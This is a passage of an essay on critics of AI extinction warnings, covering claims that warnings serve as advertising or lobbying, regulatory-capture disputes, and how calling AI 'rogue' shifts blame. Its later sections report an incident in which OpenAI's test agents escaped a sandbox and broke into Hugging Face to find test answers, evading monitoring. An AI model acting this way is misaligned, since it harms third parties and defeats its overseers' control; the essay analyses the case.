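They say that ordinary optimism leads founders to overrate their chances and that the profession has got used to frightening odds, a less dramatic explanation than the story of Prometheus. They also suspect that some executives never believed their own warnings. They point out that many clever people have harmed themselves in this way. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died when one of his experimental engines exploded in 1930. Isaac Newton, they write, poisoned himself with mercury during decades of fruitless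 alchemy. They do not think the people who run AI companies are unusually reckless, but they think those people's mistakes would have far worse consequences than most.

Unlike the religious version of the charge, this one can be tested by someone who doesn't believe in God, which is an advantage. They can ask whether a company has a detailed plan, whether independent engineers accept the plan, and whether past projects kept their safety promises. But this version is also biased against founders of AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who truly understood the threat did not start such companies, so a founder who understood the argument and rejected it for good reasons would still be counted as not understanding it.

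### Whether a warning can be proud

The prophet Jeremiah compared idols to scarecrows in a cucumber field and told people not to fear them, because they can do no harm. This is probably the oldest form of the criticism that such fear is misplaced. Someone who fears an idol believes in its power as much as someone who prays to it. If superintelligence is an idol of this kind, the executive who promises it and the researcher who dreads it are making the same mistake.

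Jeremiah could say this because he was sure that the statues could do nothing. Nobody can be that sure about AI after the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The incident does not show that superintelligence is possible, but it means that the comparison with idols needs an argument about what machines can do. Without one, calling the fear idolatrous assumes that the danger is imaginary.

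Greek tragedy distinguishes people who give warnings from people guilty of hubris. The ghost in the *Persians* is not guilty of hubris for describing what it leads to, and Cassandra, who foresees murder in Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, suffers because nobody believes her. Someone who says that we cannot control something and should leave it alone is asserting a human limit. They may still be overconfident in their forecast, as Yudkowsky arguably is when he puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% or more, but they are not trying to exceed human powers.

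The accusation of pride is harder to rebut for people who both warn about AI and build it. Amodei thinks AI could go catastrophically wrong and that his company, Anthropic, should be among those developing it. He may be right that rivals would carry on without him. But his position requires confidence that Anthropic can handle a danger that its own researchers say it does not yet have a plan to address.

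Even people who want to stop sometimes share the builders' ultimate aim. In a footnote to their essay, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Sutton and Page that never building AI smarter than humans would be a tragedy. They object to racing ahead before anyone knows how to do it safely. If researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want someone to build one eventually. Better engineering would not remove Leo's objection, because he would still ask whether the people building it wanted to leave humanity behind.

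## Warnings of extinction as advertising and as lobbying

Many of the best-known people who warn about superintelligence work for companies trying to build it, and critics have long suspected that the warnings are good for business. Some think they work as advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful. Others think they work as lobbying, because frightened lawmakers ask the companies for advice and then write rules that suit the companies.

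Both accounts could be true even if no one is lying. A warning can attract investors whatever the speaker's motive, so evidence that warnings bring in money does not show that people give them for that reason.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to criticize academics and journalists who, in his view, took start-ups' press releases at face value and added dire predictions. He argued that a critic who attacked an app for controlling teenagers' minds was telling advertisers that the app worked. Presenters at Vice later applied the word to warnings that AI will fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paper clips, and joked that people tell you such things when they're selling something.

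It is less obvious why a seller would give such warnings. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines the Ford Motor Company publishing a slick report on its fear that F-150 trucks may burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He accuses AI companies of doing this and calls it "doom trolling". But Ford would never publish that report, because catching fire doesn't make a truck better. Danger helps sell a product only when it signals something buyers want. With AI it might, since a model that can break into other people's computers can also find the security holes in the buyer's own. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this point about extinction warnings in general.

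For a warning to work as advertising, listeners have to infer from it that the product is powerful. They then have to discount the danger, perhaps because it seems remote or because the company sounds responsible, but remember the power. Finally, they have to invest, buy or apply for a job. The discounting is the step that needs explaining, and there is some evidence for it. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, either with or without a health warning. Among smokers who expected delivery the next day, those who saw the warning bought less, but among those who expected to wait three months, they bought more. The researchers thought that side effects seem less important from a distance, while the seller's honesty still counts. Cigarettes are very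 different from superintelligence, but the experiment at least shows that a frightening warning can increase sales.

### Boosters and doomers

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at the research institute Gebru founded, go further in their book *The AI Con*. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "boosters", who promise that AI will solve our problems, and "doomers", who expect it to kill us, both think AI is a real thing whose arrival is imminent and inevitable. They disagree only about the outcome, although people usually picture them at opposite ends of a spectrum.

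Bender doubts that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. She says that since John McCarthy coined the term in 1955, people have used it to attract research funding, then US defence department money, and now venture capital. She calls one of their methods "citations to the future", excusing a product's faults by pointing to what it will do later. Nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by saying that a later model will get 50. A warning about superintelligence is also a citation to the future, and anyone who believes it has accepted a flattering forecast of the industry's progress.

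Boosters and doomers share a belief about how powerful AI will become, but that doesn't count against the belief. In 1945, generals who wanted more atomic bombs and physicists who wanted international control of them agreed that the bombs worked. Bender is less accurate about inevitability. Yudkowsky and Soares differ substantially from boosters because they want a treaty to prevent superintelligence, which they think governments can still do.

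Hanna adds that the two groups contain many of the same people. That is partly true, since many alignment researchers work for AI companies. But her example was *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who she said works at OpenAI. He had left in 2024, after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly.

Richard Seymour applied the idea of criti-hype to Coxon and Hubinger on 16 September, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers talk about its "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do. He thinks criti-hype takes advantage of people slipping from this convenient way of speaking into believing that goals inside the machine cause things to happen. Like Gowers's old argument about wants, this does little to support his case, since the agents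 that attacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

His account of the money is better. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He asks why people would keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and answers, "The risk is the justification." The builders reason that if conscientious people don't build it, less conscientious people will. He cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, says that climate change won't kill everyone but AI could. Fears like that helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. So a sincere fear can raise money without salesmanship if the person who feels it decides to fund a more careful builder.

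### Whether fear sells

If warnings work as advertising, money should follow them, and companies that warn should find it easier to raise than similar companies that don't.

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that these warnings do attract money. If a company is building humanity's last invention, he says, investors may stop applying normal business measures to it. He thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, and how OpenAI could reach a valuation of about $500 billion without a consistent path to supporting itself. OpenAI has even told investors, in a notice that would frighten them away from most firms, that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that nobody knows what role money will play once artificial general intelligence exists.

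But the promise of such a machine would justify the same valuation without any mention of extinction. To show that the warnings add to the valuation, critics would have to compare companies that warn with companies that don't, and a rough comparison doesn't support the claim. Nvidia and Meta have attracted enormous sums, although neither Jensen Huang nor Mark Zuckerberg is best known for warning that his products might cause human extinction.

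The warnings suddenly became much louder in September 2026, which allows another rough test of the advertising account. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that the people who profit from AI and those who would profit from investment in AI safety are likely to be the same. She also acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen in the days before she wrote. If the warnings worked as advertising, share prices should have risen, although they move for many reasons.

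Two months later Anthropic went public in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Evidently a company can go public successfully after its own head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%, but that doesn't show that his estimate helped. Investors could have been buying a business with fast-growing sales and ignoring its staff's warnings.

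Some people in the industry think the warnings cost it money. In August 2026 Baker, a critic of Amodei, complained that Amodei was feeding the public's hostility to AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres. According to Fortune (2026), Baker feared this was making business difficult for AI companies and wanted Amodei to present a more positive image. An essay in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says Anthropic's executives have scared the corporations that license their products. Officials may also take the warnings seriously. Anthropic has announced that the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Whatever the reason for that order, a company that persuades a government its product is dangerous risks losing permission to sell it.

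The law punishes companies that mislead investors, but lawyers fill securities filings with every risk they can imagine, to protect the company from being sued. Microsoft warned in its 2018 annual report that its AI algorithms might be flawed and its data biased, and nobody took this for a boast. A mention of extinction in a filing would therefore prove little about whether executives believe the warning or use it as advertising. Leaving it out would be more revealing if the chief executive talked about extinction everywhere else.

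The advertising account looks strongest for recruitment. A researcher who thinks AI could be catastrophic but wants to work on it anyway will probably prefer an employer that shares the concern. O'Sullivan says OpenAI recruited people with talk of saving humanity, and that safety teams then give a company moral cover for moving fast. He points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned.

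O'Sullivan concludes that it was "never about saving humanity", but the episode can't show this, because employees may have thought that Altman was the best person to do that. The episode does show that a board with a mission to protect humanity could not restrain a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep.

### Reluctant guardians

O'Sullivan's larger argument is that companies gain political power by making a hypothetical catastrophe the centre of public debate. He thinks they have cast themselves as "reluctant guardians", who know something terrible and must carry the responsibility for it. In his view, the warnings make them seem indispensable, and they justify whatever they spend by pointing to the race against less careful rivals, in China or at Meta. Their claim to special responsibility also helps them avoid democratic oversight. When executives say that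 nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean "you can't stop us".

He also thinks the companies benefit from the usual forecast that human-level AI is five to twenty years away, because it justifies huge investments now while delaying any accountability. Some forecasters now name 2027, which would not give the companies that delay.

O'Sullivan is fair to many of the people he criticises. He credits Bostrom with turning incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, and says abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later informed policy. He objects that companies and politicians distort these ideas. He thinks the ideas spread because effective altruists paid for research and placed people in government. By his account, then, executives took up an existing fear of superintelligence.

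He wants developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and he wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Many risk advocates want the same things. This is a gap in the guardian argument, because people can believe that superintelligence is dangerous without trusting the companies to protect them from it. Jacobin itself had published such a view eight days before Seymour's article, in Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Lovely treats the risks as real and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

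According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. If so, Lovely and Futrelle were addressing a movement that had mostly stayed out of the argument. Companies are more likely to become the guardians when people who distrust them dismiss the danger and leave others to discuss it.

### Too little regulation or too much

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to bind them so that those rules work in their favor. Gebru and the US government's leading opponent of AI regulation both accuse the AI companies of it, but they mean nearly opposite things.

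On *Democracy Now!* on 1 October 2026, Gebru accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable they are. In her view, the companies want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days earlier, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). In mid-September, Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) had carried campaigners' warnings against letting the executives who were calling for regulation regulate themselves.

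David Sacks thinks the warnings produce too much regulation. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Fortune describes the supposed strategy as frightening the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which then eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes much the same case.

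Gebru and Sacks expect different behavior from companies that warn of extinction, although a company could in theory want gentle rules for itself and harsh ones for everybody else. If Sacks is right, they should lobby for expensive requirements and oppose exemptions for small firms. If Gebru is right, they should talk about catastrophe in general terms, sign voluntary commitments and resist laws that could cost them money.

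Gebru and Sacks both want existing liability law to apply. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the companies in September 2026 to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products. A company could answer both critics by accepting new safety rules without asking for protection from lawsuits in return.

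### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's record fits Gebru's account fairly well. In May 2023 Altman told US senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. In June, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied officials in Brussels to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk.

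In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as an attack that caused mass casualties. If the biggest companies had been talking about extinction to get rules that only they could afford, they should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that softened the bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

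Anthropic's record is harder to classify. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, Amodei argued against it in The New York Times and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have supported the freeze.

That September Anthropic endorsed another Californian bill, SB 53, which required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and fined them for failing to follow them. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading companies already followed, and it praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller firms. The exemptions weaken Sacks's argument, since rules that spare start-ups are unlikely to destroy them. But Gebru gets some support from Anthropic's statement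 that it already followed the practices, because a law requiring what a company already does places little new burden on it. Such a law is still worth more than a voluntary policy, which a company can drop when a rival pulls ahead.

Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied to Sacks by listing what the company and the administration had in common. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" for similar reasons. The point about customers is good, but it covers only start-ups that build on Anthropic's models, not those that compete with them.

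Sacks has better evidence in the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, and some people in Washington talked of restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter against restricting open-weight AI. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, and restrictions would plainly help it because its own models are closed. Amodei said that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Someone who sincerely worried about misuse would also have declined to sign, since nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The signatories had interests too; Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people can run models.

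Sacks also objected to the plan for companies to slow down together. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and that the companies should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But companies that made such an agreement might need the suspension he opposes, because antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

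He is right, though, that an agreement on safety can look a lot like a cartel, because both limit what the members produce and keep prices up. It matters who sets the limits and who checks that companies respect them. Amodei's answer was to bring in outside evaluators, but Sacks questioned whether the evaluator METR was independent enough.

### Who means it

On 16 September Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Little evidence supports this. Coxon gave up his equity by leaving, and he attacked his former employer just before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that researchers at OpenAI, who had no reason to promote a competitor, also backed him. Paul Christiano, a former head of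 safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, backed him too. A senior Pentagon official, however, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Seymour admits that saying your product could wipe out humanity seems a strange way to publicise it, but answers that this is what criti-hype means. That answer makes his theory very hard to refute. If employees' praise and their public accusations that the company is gambling with everyone's lives are both advertising, it isn't clear what an employee could say that would count against the theory.

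Many of the critics, including Ball and Seymour, don't think the people giving these warnings are lying. Some of those people, such as Hinton and Gowers, have no AI product to sell.

Lennard prefers not to speculate about what billionaires believe, but argues that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" for them to avoid dealing with the harms they already cause. She finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. But they also spoke up within days of a front-page resignation and a few weeks after their own models had broken into other people's computers, so it would have been stranger for them to say nothing.

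The advertising account explains why warnings of extinction have not ruined the companies whose staff give them, and why some worried researchers choose to work there. It doesn't explain where the fear came from, because people who already felt it founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, which helps explain why many of their staff share it.

The strength of the lobbying account depends on the version. Sacks's version explains little beyond Anthropic's absence from the letter on open-weight models, since the richest companies have mostly fought strict rules. Gebru's version fits OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 and the voluntary standards of September 2026, although a president who called the fear of rogue AI a hoax was unlikely to ask for more anyway. Anthropic is the hardest case for both versions. It has supported binding rules, but so far mostly ones it could easily meet. Its position on a law that forced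 it to delay a profitable model would be a much better test of what its leaders believe.

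## How talk of rogue machines shifts responsibility away from people

A company can also benefit from how others describe its mistakes. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, many journalists reported that AI had "gone rogue". Several critics objected that this wording protects OpenAI.

Critics object to agentive framing, which makes an AI system, and not its makers or operators, the subject of the action. The maker then looks like a bystander or even a victim. Readers wonder what the machine wanted and whether anyone could have stopped it. They are less likely to ask the questions that would establish negligence: who ran the test, which precautions that person skipped and who should pay for the damage. Fortune (2026) called the effect convenient for AI companies and quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks phrases like "going rogue" make AI even harder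 to control.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running them as agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Hundreds of agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, where they could look for answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but it didn't learn whose agents they were until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

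OpenAI (2026) titled its first announcement, on 21 July, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", with no mention of a rogue machine. Sam Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Gebru called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". Gebru pointed out that Hugging Face had actually caught someone using bots to exploit its security holes.

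Journalists and commentators added most of the dramatic language. PBS called the agents "the culprit" and reported that hundreds of them had "conspired". After investigators published two reports at the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about an AI civilisation whose members had plotted on a hidden message board. Olson (2026) complained in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that such language distracted people from OpenAI's human failures. She also objected to calling AI companies "labs", because the word makes a business sound like a neutral research institute. By then, according to The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, readers could attribute the attack either to OpenAI, which had lost control of its own tools, or to a succession of AI civilisations.

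A single sentence about the case shows how much depends on the subject of the verb.

- With the machine as the actor: AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.
- With the company as the actor: OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, accidentally left them a route to the internet and failed to stop them before they broke into Hugging Face.

Both sentences are true. The version about the agents mentions no human decision, so a curious reader will ask why the agents did it and whether they might do it again. The version about OpenAI describes two mistakes and one deliberate choice, and a reader can ask who was in charge each time. But it omits the fact that worries risk advocates most, that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a fair account has to include that too.

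### The precautions OpenAI missed

The details about the safeguards and the route to the internet come from Melanie Mitchell, whose account Ball summarised. Operators could also have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. Mitchell concluded that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place". Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) does say that the AI had "gone rogue", but it confirms an important part of her account, that the agents reached the internet while the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers.

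Critics could also draw on OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* adds that OpenAI teams saw misaligned behaviour in late May and did not raise the alarm.

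The report also estimated how much some precautions would have helped. CyberScoop quotes its finding that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had a reason to leave those out, because researchers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to OpenAI's automatic review system, which need not have interfered with the test. The report found that this system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

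Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks describing AI models as if they act on their own helps OpenAI by absolving it of responsibility and making its models seem unstoppable, when the company "just didn't do the basics". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argued in the newspaper De Tijd that the agents had no malicious intentions and were working under a scoring system that rewarded bad behaviour and a monitoring system that missed it. In her view, treating the agents as people shields these blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration.

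Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at the University of Nottingham, found a subtler version of the problem in the outside review that OpenAI commissioned. The reviewers called the agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" and said they carried out "workstreams" and "R&D projects". Ball quotes Nerlich's complaint that nobody described the corporations as "principal investigators", with norms and ethics of their own. A principal investigator is the scientist responsible for a study, and the reviewers did not give that title to the company that set the agents to work.

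This is partly a result of the reviewers' assignment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the models had behaved. Such a review would naturally be mostly about agents, but OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on that subject, and the account of OpenAI's missed warnings came from OpenAI itself.

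### Bridges, dogs and tigers

Gebru gave the best-known version of the objection in a Wired interview on 11 September, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon. She asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She argued that when a bridge falls, nobody analyses whether it was ethical or sentient. People want to know who made it so flimsy, and builders need permits before they start.

The comparison with a bridge works well for deciding who is liable but less well for predicting what will go wrong, because a bridge doesn't search for its own weaknesses. Agents trying to score well on a test may try one route after another until something works, so they are likely to find a gap that would otherwise have stayed harmless.

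Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* compares AI agents to a dog whose owner has strapped a weedwhacker to it, hoping it will clear the back garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars in the street, people say that dogs are unpredictable and that it was stupid to attach something dangerous to one, not that the dog has gone rogue.

A company that describes its product as wild and cunning does not obviously reduce its own responsibility, because the law on dangerous animals doesn't favour their owners. In England and much of the United States, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does after escaping, even if the cage was well built. For dogs, courts have traditionally considered whether the owner knew that the particular dog was dangerous. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in May, which puts the company in roughly the position of an owner whose dog has already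 bitten someone.

### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

People blamed computers for human mistakes long before there were AI agents. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to holding anyone accountable when a computer causes harm. A system has so many contributors that none of them feels responsible for the whole. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable. Companies own software but disclaim liability for what it does. Finally, people use the computer as a scapegoat.

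Nissenbaum thought the computer was a tempting scapegoat because there is some truth in blaming it. It often does work that a person used to do, and it may be the most immediate cause of the harm. But it cannot apologise, compensate a victim or change its behaviour for fear of a lawsuit. Pope Leo similarly writes in his encyclical that AI systems bear no responsibility for consequences.

Her point about bugs also fits the 2026 case. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, accuses OpenAI of wanting people to see the hacks as an inevitable result of more powerful AI. If they were inevitable, nobody was careless, but Mitchell's list of missing precautions suggests that they were quite easy to avoid.

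Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict what it will do, so if it causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. He thought society would have to either give up these machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

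But someone who can't predict exactly what a machine will do may still know that it could do something dangerous, and can decide not to run it or to run it behind better barriers. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls it "an open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this. If she is right, there is no responsibility gap in this case. The idea of a gap fits better where a small firm adapts another firm's model, which then fails in a way neither firm had reason to expect.

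Blaming a person instead of a machine does not guarantee that the right person is blamed, because companies can also escape blame when it falls on a junior worker. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both Uber's safety culture and the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

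### What a court would want to know

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been aboard was away. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

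B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a break-in would cost its victim $20 million and has a 1% chance of happening unless somebody monitors the agents. Monitoring that would prevent it is then worth up to $200,000. If staff see agents getting out and the chance rises to 20%, that monitoring is worth up to $4 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the warnings that OpenAI missed matter more to a negligence claim than the agents' motives. A company also gains nothing under this formula by calling its machine extraordinarily powerful, since that increases both the probability and the size of the loss.

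Air Canada tried something close to a rogue-machine defence in 2024. Its website chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

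Product liability, which Gebru and Sacks both want to preserve, would probably help less in this case. It mostly protects people from defective products supplied to customers, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The European Union's new product liability directive, whose rules were due to take effect on 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. But only individual people can claim under it, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

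The gap is widest in criminal law. The main American statute on hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nothing so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended such access. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* recommends an essay by Laurie Voss on whether the law could hold anyone accountable. The difficulty comes from the requirement of intent, so it would remain even if journalists stopped writing "rogue".

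### Whether wording changes whom people blame

Ordinary readers don't apply Hand's formula, and wording may influence them more than it influences judges. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky tested how wording affects blame in *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010). Participants read about a woman who accidentally started a restaurant fire. Some read that she had toppled a candle, and others that the candle had toppled. The first group thought she should pay about 36% more towards the damage. The experiment shows that grammar alone can shift blame away from a person, though it didn't involve AI.

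Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested an idea closer to the critics' claim in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). They told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants shifted more blame from the human user to the AI when the system seemed more sophisticated.

Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) describes three studies of how much people blame AI and companies for harm, based on real cases. Participants who were told the AI's name, age, height and hobby saw it as more human and blamed it more. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. So people may blame a humanlike machine without blaming its owner any less.

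Other results go against the critics. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by Ziv Epstein and three colleagues, found that when an AI was described as an agent instead of a tool, people held the artist who used it less responsible and the technologists behind it more responsible. OpenAI both made and used its agents, so it is hard to tell from this result whether describing them as agents would help the company. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), by Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi, found across eight experiments that consumers forgave a brand more easily for an algorithm's mistake than for an employee's, but were harsher when the algorithm seemed human. If that holds for AI agents, a company in trouble would do better to describe them as ordinary software, much as OpenAI did with its phrase "security incident during model evaluation".

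Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran three studies with 1,153 participants for *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Participants blamed designers and users more when they thought an AI had acted harmfully or unfairly, but these judgments had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. This suggests that people don't overlook human responsibility as easily as critics fear.

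The experiments give good support to the idea that people blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. The evidence is mixed on whether they then blame its maker less. All the experiments used invented or simplified cases. A closer test would give people the two sentences about Hugging Face and ask how much OpenAI should pay.

### When "rogue" is accurate

Reporters who followed the advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) would avoid the phrase "go rogue". But many people who use it mean something specific. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, applies it to agents that acted "without the knowledge or approval of any human". This describes what people knew and approved, so it can be true of a machine with no inner life.

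Scott Alexander defends the phrase in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that people who insist nothing went rogue are missing the point. He accepts that in one sense the AI only did what OpenAI told it to, which was to answer the test questions. OpenAI presumably did not also tell it to avoid stealing the answers from another company. But risk advocates have always expected misaligned AI to pursue the goal it was given in ways its makers never wanted.

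The disagreement affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If the only fault was a badly sealed test environment, OpenAI can seal the next one properly and carry on. But if the agents' conduct was also at fault, better seals are not enough, because companies sell agents so that customers can connect them to the internet. Critics who dismiss the agents' behaviour as a distraction could therefore ask too little of OpenAI.

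An accurate report that an AI disobeyed can also strengthen the case against the company that built it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, told KQED that this was the first very big example of a highly capable AI acting against its creator's intentions in a way that harmed a third party. A developer that knows its systems may do this has more reason to take precautions than one whose systems reliably obey. It is also harder for OpenAI to explain why it carried on developing a model if the model is more dangerous. Platformer pointed to OpenAI's policy, which says the company will "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked OpenAI whether this model qualified and got no answer that day.

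Risk advocates have also written about OpenAI's failures. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, the post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls the hack fortunate because it is the only reason outsiders know about "severe internal failures at OpenAI".

The criticism is stronger against words that imply a motive. Investigators can check whether an agent "acted without approval", while "conspired" suggests a shared plan to do wrong. Newport objects to people who present excerpts from the agents' written reasoning as proof of malice. A language model is trained on a great deal of science fiction and may be repeating its clichés, which is a good reason to be careful with what agents write about themselves.

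### Whether the framing shielded the companies

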